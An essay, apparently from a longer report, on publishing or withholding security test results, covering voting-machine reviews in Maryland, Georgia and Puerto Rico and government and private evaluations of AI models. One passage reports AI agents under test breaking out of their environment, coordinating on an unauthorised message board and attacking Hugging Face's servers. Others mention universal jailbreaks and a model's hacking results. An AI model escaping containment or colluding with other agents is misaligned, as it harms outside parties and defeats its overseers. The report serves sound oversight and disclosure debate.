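Rubin was also one of ten outside experts whom the Defense Department asked to review SERVE, a $22 million system built by the consulting firm Accenture. The department wanted up to 100,000 service members and other Americans abroad to use it to vote from their own computers in 2004.

In January 2004 four of the ten, Rubin, David Jefferson, Barbara Simons and David Wagner, published a report under their own names. Wagner later led the source code work in California's 2007 review. Their main worry was the voter's computer. A virus there could change a vote before the software encrypted it, while the screen still showed the voter's real choice. The server would receive a correctly encrypted false vote, and there would be no paper record to check it against. One person in another country could do this to thousands of voters. The four saw no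 way to repair SERVE, because the weakness lay in ordinary PCs and the internet, and they urged the department to stop developing it.

The department at first continued to support the project, and the project's defenders pointed out that the other six experts had not signed the report. About two weeks later, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz ordered that the system not be used in the November election because the department could not assure the legitimacy of the votes. The timing and the stated reason make it very likely that the report was decisive.

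The four were free to publish for several reasons. The Pentagon did not pay their salaries, so it could do little to punish them beyond not inviting them back. Jefferson was the most exposed because he worked for a federal weapons laboratory, but that laboratory belongs to the Energy Department. No confidentiality agreement appears to have given the Pentagon a veto over publication. Their argument also relied little on confidential details of SERVE, because most of it applied to any system that let people vote from home computers.

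The four panel members who issued the warning did not need a majority. If the panel had required consensus, their six colleagues could have kept the warning from the public just by being undecided or busy. A sponsor who convenes experts should therefore say from the start that any member may publish a dissent. Some dissents will be wrong, but the other members can respond to them.

### Georgia's sealed report

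A judge controlled the next report. Plaintiffs had sued Georgia in 2017 over its old voting machines and continued the case after the state bought a Dominion system in 2019. Their expert, Halderman, had led the attack on Washington's voting website. Through the lawsuit, he and Drew Springall of Auburn University got about 12 weeks with an ImageCast X, the touchscreen device most Georgians vote on.

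The device prints a ballot that shows the voter's choices as text and encodes them in a QR code. The scanner counts the code, which people can't read. Halderman and Springall showed that malicious software could change the code without changing the text. An attacker could install the software on one device with brief access to it, or plant it in the county's central election computer, from which it would spread to every device through the normal pre-election files.

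A 25,000-word report on the security of a voting device went to a federal court under seal in July 2021, according to Fortune (2022). Judge Amy Totenberg feared that publishing it would help hackers. In February 2022 she let CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, have a copy. For about seven months, the seal had kept the full findings from the agency best placed to warn the other states that used the device.

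CISA briefed election officials for a week before publishing an advisory in June 2022. The advisory described nine flaws and recommended defences, without giving instructions for an attack. According to CBS News' *U.S. finds no evidence flaws in Dominion voting machines*, CISA also wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. This is a good model for a partial release because it showed voters that the problem was real and gave officials the information they needed to fix it.

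Officials elsewhere objected to the test conditions, much as Sequoia had in California. The Colorado Department of State complained that a "paid expert" hired by the plaintiffs had unlimited access to the machines, with passwords and manuals, and argued that its own rules made it extremely unlikely that anyone would get weeks alone with a machine. This is a fair point about how the testers found the flaws, but it is less relevant to how long someone would need to exploit a known flaw.

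Dominion commissioned a reply from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government. MITRE examined the proposed attacks without testing a machine and judged them impractical in a real election. It assumed strict and effective control of access to the equipment. But in January 2021 allies of Donald Trump had copied Georgia's election software in the offices of Coffee County, and the copies had circulated among activists. More than two dozen computer security experts asked MITRE to retract its report.

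So each side had paid for a study that suited it. CISA worked for neither party, which makes its advisory the best reason to believe Halderman and Springall that the flaws existed. The likelihood of an attack is less settled. According to MeriTalk, CISA also thought that existing safeguards made it "very unlikely" that the flaws could affect an election.

Totenberg unsealed a lightly redacted version in June 2023, almost two years after the plaintiffs filed it. Dominion had already written software to fix the flaws, but Georgia decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election. Officials said updating tens of thousands of devices across 159 counties was too large a job to rush. Publication let voters argue with that decision but did not change it. Ahead of the November 2026 election, Princeton CITP's post *Georgia still using tragicomically insecure voting system* argued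 that the state could at least switch to hand-marked ballots, which its scanners could already count.

### Does publication help attackers?

The argument for withholding findings is stronger for voting machines than for most software. A browser maker can send everyone a fix within days, but fixing a voting machine may require new certification and a visit from a technician, and no county wants to change its software just before an election. A detailed report can therefore give attackers a method that works for years.

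No known attack on an election followed the Maryland papers, the SERVE report or the unsealing in Georgia, but this is only mildly reassuring. Maryland used its touchscreens without paper records for another decade, so a careful attack might have left no trace. Georgia's record is slightly better evidence because its ballots carry text that people can check, though a recount that relies on the QR codes would miss fraud.

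The effects of secrecy are easier to assess. In Maryland, the academics' paper was already public when the state redacted SAIC's report, so attackers could still read about the worst flaws in the code. SERVE's critics had no secrets to reveal. In Georgia, the software had leaked before the plaintiffs filed the report, and the seal mostly kept the analysis from voters and other states. A serious attacker could have worked from the copied software, although the report would have saved months of work.

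The case for withholding passwords, working attack code and the exact steps of an attack is much stronger than the case for withholding a flaw's existence, its severity or what officials can do about it. California's testers made roughly this division in 2007 by putting sensitive details in confidential appendices. A sponsor can write the division into the contract, set a date after which the testers may publish, and let someone other than the system owner settle disputes over what to withhold. A judge can settle them, though Judge Totenberg took a long time to do so.

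The other argument for secrecy is that reports of flaws damage voters' trust. No one measured trust before and after a release in any of these cases, so they can't show whether the argument is right. Events in 2025 and 2026 test it more directly, because White House officials used it to hold back a report and the president then told the country that its elections were vulnerable.

### Federal work since 2025

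At least five pieces of federal work on election security came to light in this period, and people often confuse them.

| Work | Who ordered it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Review of CISA's own election work, early 2025 | CISA's acting director | No report |
| Secret purchase and hacking of a voting machine, 2025 | Political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security | CISA did not carry out the request |
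| Examination of Puerto Rico's machines, 2025 | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | No report by August 2026, but the testers described their findings that month |
| Wider study of US voting machines | ODNI | No report by mid-June 2026 |
| Tests of election software and networks, 2019 to 2024 | CISA, with Idaho National Laboratory | A summary in July 2026 |

The first was CISA's review of its own election security work, not a test of voting machines. Bridget Bean, the agency's acting director, paused all of that work during the review, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). In a March letter to Congress, CISA (2025) said it had completed an initial review with "a particular focus" on work related to misinformation and disinformation, following an executive order on censorship. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a story carried by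 Newsday, that the review was internal and that CISA did not plan to release it.

Two Democrats in Congress, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, asked for a copy of CISA's election security review. Padilla and Morelle's April letter (2025) was their third. CISA had been giving thousands of local election offices free security help, and critics quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA completed its election security review* said that keeping the review secret left those who protect elections uncertain. An agency may reasonably keep some internal advice private, but these offices needed to know which services would return, and a two-page summary could have told them without helping any attacker.

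A sponsor can plan for secrecy from the start. A few months into President Trump's second term, appointees at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, asked the agency to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report back so that the findings could go to the White House. Mannix and Clark (2026), in *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine*, attribute this to two former officials. Researchers often buy used voting machines, and there is nothing wrong with testing one without the vendor's approval. The problem was that findings sent only to the White House would not have reached the vendor or the counties that used the machine, and the president had spent years claiming that voting machines had cheated him.

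### The Puerto Rico examination

In May 2025, staff from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, took Dominion voting machines that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 elections. The director, Tulsi Gabbard, was looking into election security for Trump. Reuters tied the operation to allegations that Venezuela had hacked the machines. Gabbard's office denied that link and said it was looking for technical vulnerabilities, according to Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* (2026).

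ODNI gave the job to Mojave Research, a small Virginia security firm that already worked for it and had never tested an election system. The team spent about six weeks working in chief executive Jason Wareham's basement. They found at least 12 serious vulnerabilities in commercial software on the system and exploited five. They also found reused passwords, disabled firewalls and working cellular modems, which opened a way into software that officials had thought was isolated. They found no evidence that anyone had used these weaknesses or changed a vote.

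That last finding is tentative. Mojave had examined one manufacturer's system from one jurisdiction, called its report of about 100 pages preliminary, and wanted another six months to a year with the data. Six weeks is enough to establish that a password is weak, but it may not be enough to detect a skilled intruder, who may leave few traces. Still, the finding is somewhat more credible because it ran against the interests of Mojave's sponsor, which had every reason to welcome evidence of tampering.

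Kurt Olsen, a lawyer who had worked to overturn the 2020 result and was advising Trump, repeatedly told the team it was "clearly doing it wrong", according to a source quoted by Landay, Banco and Stewart of Reuters. Olsen then sent the president a message accusing the firm of serving the "deep state" and secretly taking money from George Soros, the Democratic donor. Wareham, a Republican, responded with financial records and a declaration under penalty of perjury. Lyngaas of CNN reviewed the declaration for *When they didn’t find fraud while testing a voting machine*, along with an October email saying that ODNI had issued a stop-work order.

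ODNI says the contract ended because Mojave had finished its analysis. Reuters' *Trump’s ‘Stop the Steal’ lawyer pushed for voter fraud evidence* (2026) reported that an ODNI official said Olsen was not involved in the Puerto Rico examination but did not dispute that he had dealt with the agency on voting security. Mojave's executives say officials had asked them to expand the team from about ten people to 60 and had already given them money for equipment. Their version is more convincing because a stop-work order is an odd way to end a finished job, but they lost the contract and may be biased. Wareham believes the findings were part of the reason the contract ended, but admits to having no direct proof that the White House ordered the firm's removal.

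The firm says the pressure on it did not affect the text. Its chief technology officer, Manbir Gulati, said the ODNI staff who supervised the work never asked for anything untrue or politically slanted, and both executives say those officials accepted the findings. The testers reached their conclusions independently but lost control of publication, as SAIC's testers had in Maryland.

ODNI received the report in July 2025. In February 2026 it confirmed the examination and said, in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that it had found "extremely concerning" practices that posed a significant risk to US elections. ODNI gave no detailed evidence, so the public had only the sponsor's alarming summary, and election officials in other states could not use it to check whether the same modem was switched on there.

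In August 2026 Wareham and Gulati described their findings at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, but the government still held the report itself. Liberty Vote, which had bought Dominion, said it had never received the report. Gulati said the firm had been talking to Liberty, which planned no changes before November. Both statements can be true, since a company can discuss a report without receiving it.

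Fear of helping attackers does not explain this secrecy well. None of the 12 flaws in the commercial software was new, and all of them already had fixes. If ODNI had wanted to protect elections while keeping the details from hackers, it could have used coordinated disclosure, starting with the vendor. Thirteen months after Mojave delivered its report, the vendor said it still had no copy.

### What the White House held back and what it released

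ODNI also wrote a broader study of weaknesses in the nation's voting machines, and White House officials delayed it for months. Reuters' *White House delays release of US voting machine study as midterms near* gives two reasons, citing three anonymous sources. Some officials feared the study would undermine voters' confidence, particularly among Republicans. Others thought it did not go far enough in supporting Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. Neither objection seems to have been about the study's accuracy.

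The delay left states less time to make repairs. ODNI officials and outside advisers had urged the White House to start repairs in late 2025, because working with the states takes months. A source told Landay and colleagues that states would have to begin by May 2026 to finish Mojave's recommended repairs before the November elections. Two sources said that by June nobody had put the plan into effect.

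On 16 July 2026 Trump gave a televised address on election security, and the White House released a large set of declassified documents. The White House page *Election Integrity* presents them as proof that voting machines are "extremely exposed to attack". ABC News' *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026) found intelligence assessments in the set that concluded the main systems would be hard to manipulate widely enough to change a result, and that audits and paper records would very likely expose the attempt. Colvin and Tucker's *Trump says these documents prove his false claims of election fraud* (2026) reports that many other pages were so heavily redacted that their findings were unclear.

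The set included a CISA report on its tests with Idaho National Laboratory between 2019 and 2024. The report is dated 13 July, three days before the speech, and Bower, Curlee and colleagues (2026) infer in *Everything Trump's Election Speech Did Not Prove* that CISA wrote it for the occasion. CISA had told the owner of each product or network about every flaw it found, and vendors had fixed many software flaws before releasing the software.

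CISA's testers had taken full control of state and local networks "within hours or days", according to a passage quoted in CSIS's *What Do the Election Security Documents Say About Chinese Interference*. This finding is about government networks, not vote-counting machines. In its report, CISA also argued for openness, reasoning that vendors and local officials who admit problems and explain their repairs earn more trust than those who hide them.

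Publishing the CISA report was useful, and the administration deserves some credit for it. But the officials who worried in the spring that a report on flaws would shake voters' confidence worked for a president who said in July that American elections had been "left vulnerable to being rigged and stolen". The release did not include Mojave's report, although Mojave had found no sign of tampering after six weeks of looking at suspect machines. That was the finding most relevant to the president's claim, and officials would probably have published it first if concern for trust had governed their decisions.

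The White House page makes a similar charge against earlier officials, saying that in March 2020 the NSA's deputy director blocked a report on foreign targeting of US elections for fear that it would mark the agency as part of the "deep state". The source is one analyst's note of a meeting. If the note is accurate, officials in Trump's first term also based the timing of a release on how the president's supporters would react.

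Selective publication also affects later tests. Mannix and Clark report that some state authorities no longer trust the administration enough to share information with CISA. States own or control most election equipment, and CISA's testers could get into their networks only with the states' permission. A state has good reason to refuse the next test if it expects the president to cite flaws in its systems in a speech, or the government to withhold them until it needs one.

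## Publishing findings about AI models

Mojave's testers were able to describe their findings at a hacker convention, but most government evaluations of AI models stay private. The public has seen only a handful of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations. Officials can usually keep an evaluation private without an unusual order, because contracts and information laws already allow it.

### Legal grounds for withholding findings

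A developer that lends out an unreleased model will normally insist on confidentiality. American agencies often handle this with a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a government laboratory and a company work on a joint project. The federal statute governing these agreements forbids the agency to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information from the company. It also lets the agency withhold the project's results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. The second rule matters more for testing because the government produces the test scores itself.

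CAISI uses more than one kind of agreement. Its partnership with Scale, the company behind the DualChem benchmark, is a CRADA, according to FedScoop. In August 2024, NIST described the centre's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding, which are looser, usually record intentions and may not bind either side. NIST called the May 2026 documents "agreements". The text of the developers' agreements does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may delay, cut or veto a report, or whether the 2026 renegotiation changed this.

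Classification can keep a finding from being published even when the developer would be happy to see it in print. Officials may classify information if its release could damage national security. The 2009 executive order that set the modern rules barred them from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, but an outsider who suspects they have done so can rarely prove it without seeing the document.

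Anyone can ask for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Four of the nine exemptions matter most for AI tests:

- Exemption 1 covers classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, including the CRADA statute.
- Exemption 4 covers confidential business information that the government obtained from somebody else.
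- Exemption 5 covers drafts, advice and other internal discussion.

These grounds overlap, so a requester who defeats one may still lose on another. Suppose a judge rules that a jailbreak success rate is not business information because government scientists measured it. The agency could still withhold the rate for up to five years if the work took place under a CRADA and the result would have been confidential if it had come from the company. British law has similar exemptions, but officials who rely on commercial harm or national security must usually also weigh the public interest in release.

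### The unpublished NIST exercise

NIST had withheld a report on an AI test before any of the 2026 disputes. In October 2024, a few dozen AI researchers spent two days attacking AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, which specialises in testing AI, but never published the report. Will Knight revealed this in August 2025 in Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*.

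The red teams attacked Meta's Llama language model, the Anote platform for building and adjusting models, a Robust Intelligence product meant to block attacks on AI systems, and Synthesia's generator of video avatars. Staff from the companies took part. Testers judged failures against NIST's own catalogue of generative AI risks, and they found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. Some of these made the systems produce misinformation, leak personal data or help write cyberattacks. One participant told Knight that prompts in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu worked well for getting Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups.

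The count of 139 failures is not very informative by itself because it includes both serious and trivial ones. A more useful result was that participants found some risk categories in NIST's catalogue too poorly defined to use. Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who took part, said that publication would have shown others where the catalogue does and does not work for red teaming. NIST had in effect sponsored a test of its own guidance and then kept the criticism private. The companies that took part could fix their products, but other organisations went on using the guidance without knowing its faults.

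Knight's unnamed sources said that NIST held back this report and several other AI documents towards the end of the Biden administration, for fear of clashing with the incoming one. One participant suspected the reason was a move away from subjects linked to diversity. Others thought work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had taken priority over the report. NIST and the Commerce Department did not comment, and no public document shows who made the decision.

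Fear of a clash is the most plausible explanation because it accounts for several documents at once. If this is right, nobody in the new administration had to suppress anything, because officials acted on their own guesses about what their next superiors would dislike. A rule against political interference gives little protection when the people it is meant to protect make the decision themselves. Their guesses may have been only partly right. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its risk framework, but also for hackathons in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

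### The 2026 stop on CAISI's reports

Some of the events of 2026 are on paper and others depend on people who would not give their names.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | The Commerce Department removes its page on the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Press report and a later letter from a congressman |
| 9 June | A newspaper reports that officials have told CAISI to stop publishing | Unnamed sources |
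| 26 June | Senator Budd asks the White House to allow publication | Signed letter |
| 3 August | The White House says the testing framework is finished | Unnamed official speaking to reporters |
| 13 August | Representative Khanna asks why publication has stopped | Signed letter |
| 1 September | A nonprofit sues for the framework | Court filing |
| Mid-September | A White House office hands over 132 pages, nearly all redacted | Released records |
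| After September's agreement | Another White House office declines to hand over key documents | Letter that a news outlet obtained |

The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction to CAISI. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the June executive order. They worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

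It is fairly certain that publication stopped, because the Associated Press reported it as fact in November, in the story carried by ABC News. No written instruction to stop has come to light, and accounts of why it stopped and who ordered it still depend on the Journal's sources.

The word "pause" has also become less accurate. If CAISI had only to wait for the new testing framework, it could have resumed publishing in August, when the White House said the framework was finished, but three months later it had not. The administration may think that carrying out the order involves much more than finishing the framework, or it may have found the silence convenient and let it continue.

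Budd addressed the June letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the Journal, Cairncross was one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop, so Budd was appealing to someone who had probably made the decision. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and praised CAISI for exposing security weaknesses in Chinese models.

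Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained specifically that CAISI had stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), refers to the loss of material on content manipulation. CAISI may have dropped the subject from its reports and also taken the larger step of ending the reports.

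A third letter came out on the day the White House announced the framework, but it had little to do with publication. In it, five Democratic senators asked for the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

Budd and Khanna both had Chinese models in mind, and CAISI's best-known evaluations since late 2024 have also been of Chinese models, most recently DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Its best-known full reports on American models are from the joint tests with Britain in late 2024. The June instruction therefore probably removed less public information about American models than the headlines suggested, because CAISI had been publishing so little about them.

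### The dispute over the testing framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was finished, but an official gave no immediate details of how the government would report results or which measures it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework private, although it is not classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of it.

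The official said that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The complaint was filed in court by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as authoritarian government. On 7 August the group had asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme.

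The group sued on 1 September, three days before the normal 20-working-day limit ran out. It could sue early because it had asked for faster treatment, and an agency must decide on such a request within ten days. The group argues in its complaint that speed matters because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each may pass through a review that nobody outside can examine. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, the answers would be about old models.

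The complaint gives only one side's case, and it calls a formally voluntary scheme a "secret de facto regulatory regime", but the group has some grounds for the phrase. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau had issued a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two Anthropic models within 90 minutes. Developers who remember that may not feel free to decline a voluntary test.

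Even if Protect Democracy wins its case completely, the public could learn who takes part in the review and on what terms without seeing any test results. The group requested the rules of the review, not CAISI's findings, and says that it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The defendants include the export control bureau but not NIST.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded quickly. The 132 pages it provided showed almost nothing except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Later in September the group and the government reached an agreement. Even so, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration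 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Exemption 1 should not cover a document that the government calls unclassified. Exemption 5 would protect the drafts and emails, but it is a weaker ground for withholding the final text. The Supreme Court held in NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co. (1975) that an agency can't keep its working law secret as if it were advice. The White House could still argue that the framework isn't law, since no developer has to join, or that it reflects confidential advice to the president.

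The companies that most need to prepare for the tests have seen at least a draft of the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of this preview and that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published. Participants need to know the procedure. Sponsors usually keep a test secret so that the people being tested can't prepare for it, but that reason can't apply to a document that three of these companies have read.

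### What NIST and its partners still publish

NIST and CAISI both still made some public announcements. In July 2026 NIST announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will supply its own data for grading models in selected fields (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the platform starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety. The platform compares model performance, which is useful to buyers, but a genomics score would not show whether someone could get the same model to help with a pathogen.

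DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale published on 28 October, comes closer to adversarial testing. The answers to its 600 questions, such as how to carry out a type of synthesis, have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly. Models still answered most of the questions they recognised as risky. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to follow the balance of risk and benefit, but found that they did not.

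This is a real finding about safeguards, and it reached the public while CAISI's own reports were halted, but a private partner published it. Scale told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. That is a good reason, but outsiders must then trust Scale's judgement of what a correct or dangerous answer is. Scale also has business ties to the companies it grades. Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

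NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a report, published by NIST in November, on a May workshop about managing AI incidents. "SI" is the administration's term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide that CAISI opened for comment from 24 November to 22 February. Uplift is the extra help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. CAISI was therefore publishing again by late November, at least about methods, but it seems not to have published an evaluation of a named model between the June instruction and early December.

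A guide to methods helps somewhat with accountability. For instance, if CAISI recommends a control group of people working without AI, critics can later ask whether its own secret tests had one, though they would have to take the answer on trust.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI has become more open about naming the models it tests. When it published its first detailed results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colours, such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards.

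The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. In every system they tested, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. But finding one was getting harder. It took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The report mostly gave trends without saying whose model had produced which result, so it was more useful for planning policy than for choosing a product.

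By contrast, UK AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview under the model's name on 13 April 2026. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and restricted access because of its hacking ability. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, based on an industrial control system.

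Because UK AISI published the number of attempts, readers can calculate how uncertain the success rate is. If the ten attempts were independent, three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. The test showed that Mythos could take over this network unaided, but gave only a rough estimate of how often it would do so. If UK AISI had reported only that the model "sometimes" succeeded, readers could not have calculated this range.

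The institute also pointed out that its simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos would defeat a well-defended company. After California's voting machine tests, the vendor, Sequoia, had to raise that objection itself.

UK AISI did not publish full records of the attacks, which hackers could have copied. The evaluation covered only hacking, not biological risks or how well Anthropic's safeguards would hold. The institute also does not appear to publish a complete list of the models it has tested, and without one, readers can't tell how often it decides not to publish its findings.

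The Mythos evaluation is also a fairly easy test of whether the institute publishes independently, because Anthropic had already announced that the model was dangerously good at hacking and the institute largely confirmed it. Better evidence of independence would be a prompt report that named a developer and contradicted its account just before a launch.

Developers publish some of UK AISI's unfavorable findings in their own system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the institute had taken six hours to build a universal jailbreak that worked on all the harmful hacking requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, although it chose the wording itself.

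CAISI's work has also reached the public through the developer. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that the centre had found in its ChatGPT Agent product. To make such accounts less dependent on the developer, an agreement could require every system card that mentions government testers to include a short statement in the testers' own words.

### Evaluators whom developers admit

By late 2026 some private evaluators had clearer written rights to publish than CAISI's scientists. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

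In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Tester | Who can hold findings back | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The administration, and possibly the developer | None for the developer agreements |
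| UK AISI | The institute and ministers, and possibly the developer | No full terms |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can redact narrowly but has no veto | Main terms announced |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Main terms announced |

Anthropic's promise to keep redactions narrow means little unless somebody outside the company can decide whether a redaction is too wide. A request to delay publication is harmless if the evaluator can refuse it, but an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model may feel unable to refuse. A good contract would limit any delay to a fixed number of days and require the company to visibly mark each redaction and give the reason for it.

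The companies also chose these evaluators, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Their access is similar, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can decline to have its evaluators back the next year.

Evaluators working on these terms can still publish findings that embarrass the companies that invite them. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI broke out of their testing environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They published an account based on about 1,300 records of the agents' activity on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI published its own report. According to Protect Democracy, the nonprofits found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700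 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy used the case to argue that prompt disclosure is possible.

It is good evidence for that argument, but Hugging Face was an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the affair private. A dangerous result that stayed inside the company would be a harder test of the same promise.

### The security case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy have a serious argument. A criminal who reads that one model can complete a difficult step in making a toxin learns which model to use and what to ask. A foreign government might combine harmless-looking scores to find where American defences are weak. Published test questions also lose their value once developers train on them. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could tune a model to score just below it.

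These reasons support withholding the questions, the working attacks, the thresholds and some results on biological and chemical weapons. They are much weaker reasons for hiding that a test took place, which version of the model the testers had, or how long they worked. In tests of hacking ability, even the scores may be safe to publish. Mythos's scores had been public for nearly two months when officials told CAISI to stop, and Anthropic had already advertised the danger, so silence about that model can't have kept much from attackers.

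Secrecy can keep mistakes in a test from being corrected. UK AISI gave Mythos up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the company network. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so limiting them limits how long it can work. Suppose a government laboratory ran the same attack with a limit of one million tokens. The model might run out before the tenth step, and the laboratory might report that the model couldn't take over a network. A competent outsider who saw the limit would spot the mistake within minutes, but if the report were classified, the mistake could go unnoticed until someone used the model for a real attack.

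Reviewers with security clearances can catch some of these errors. The government could ask cleared scientists at a national laboratory to repeat a sample of CAISI's tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and report any disagreements to Congress. This would provide a second opinion while protecting the secrets. It would not help foreign governments, independent researchers or businesses deciding whether to install a model, who would have to trust the process despite having little reason to.

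Secrecy can also mislead customers. A developer can truthfully announce that CAISI examined its model before launch, and customers may take that as approval. CAISI can't easily correct them if it isn't allowed to publish. When officials withhold a report, they should at least publish a notice giving the model's name and version, the dates of the test, the kinds of risk covered, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the testers found anything the developer needed to fix before release. This information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The sponsor would have to require the notice in the agreement before testing begins, probably because it could be awkward for a developer preparing to launch a model.

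## Handling flaws that the state may want to keep

A notice that testers found a flaw helps only if the sponsor wants the flaw fixed, and a government with intelligence agencies may prefer to leave it open. An open flaw might let an agency read a terrorist group's messages, but someone else may also find it or steal the agency's method of exploiting it. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. One exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly kept secret for more than five years. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, but many owners had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

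### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies decide whether to disclose or keep a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010. "Equities" are the interests that agencies have in the flaw. The first Trump administration published new rules in November 2017, after the Shadow Brokers leak had added to demands for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). Those rules, usually called the VEP charter, are in the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). A flaw goes through these steps:

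1. An agency that learns of a new flaw sends it to a secretariat, which the NSA provides, and recommends disclosing or restricting it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, it discusses the case with the submitter within seven business days.
4. If they still disagree, the Equities Review Board decides. It meets monthly, looks for consensus and votes if it can't find one. An agency that loses can take the case to the National Security Council.
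5. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency normally tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The Defense Department's seat covers the NSA, Cyber Command and DC3, which runs the Pentagon's disclosure programme. No vendor or outside tester has a seat, so the people whose computers are at risk depend on officials to represent them.

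The members weigh four kinds of question:

- For defence, they ask how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a repair.
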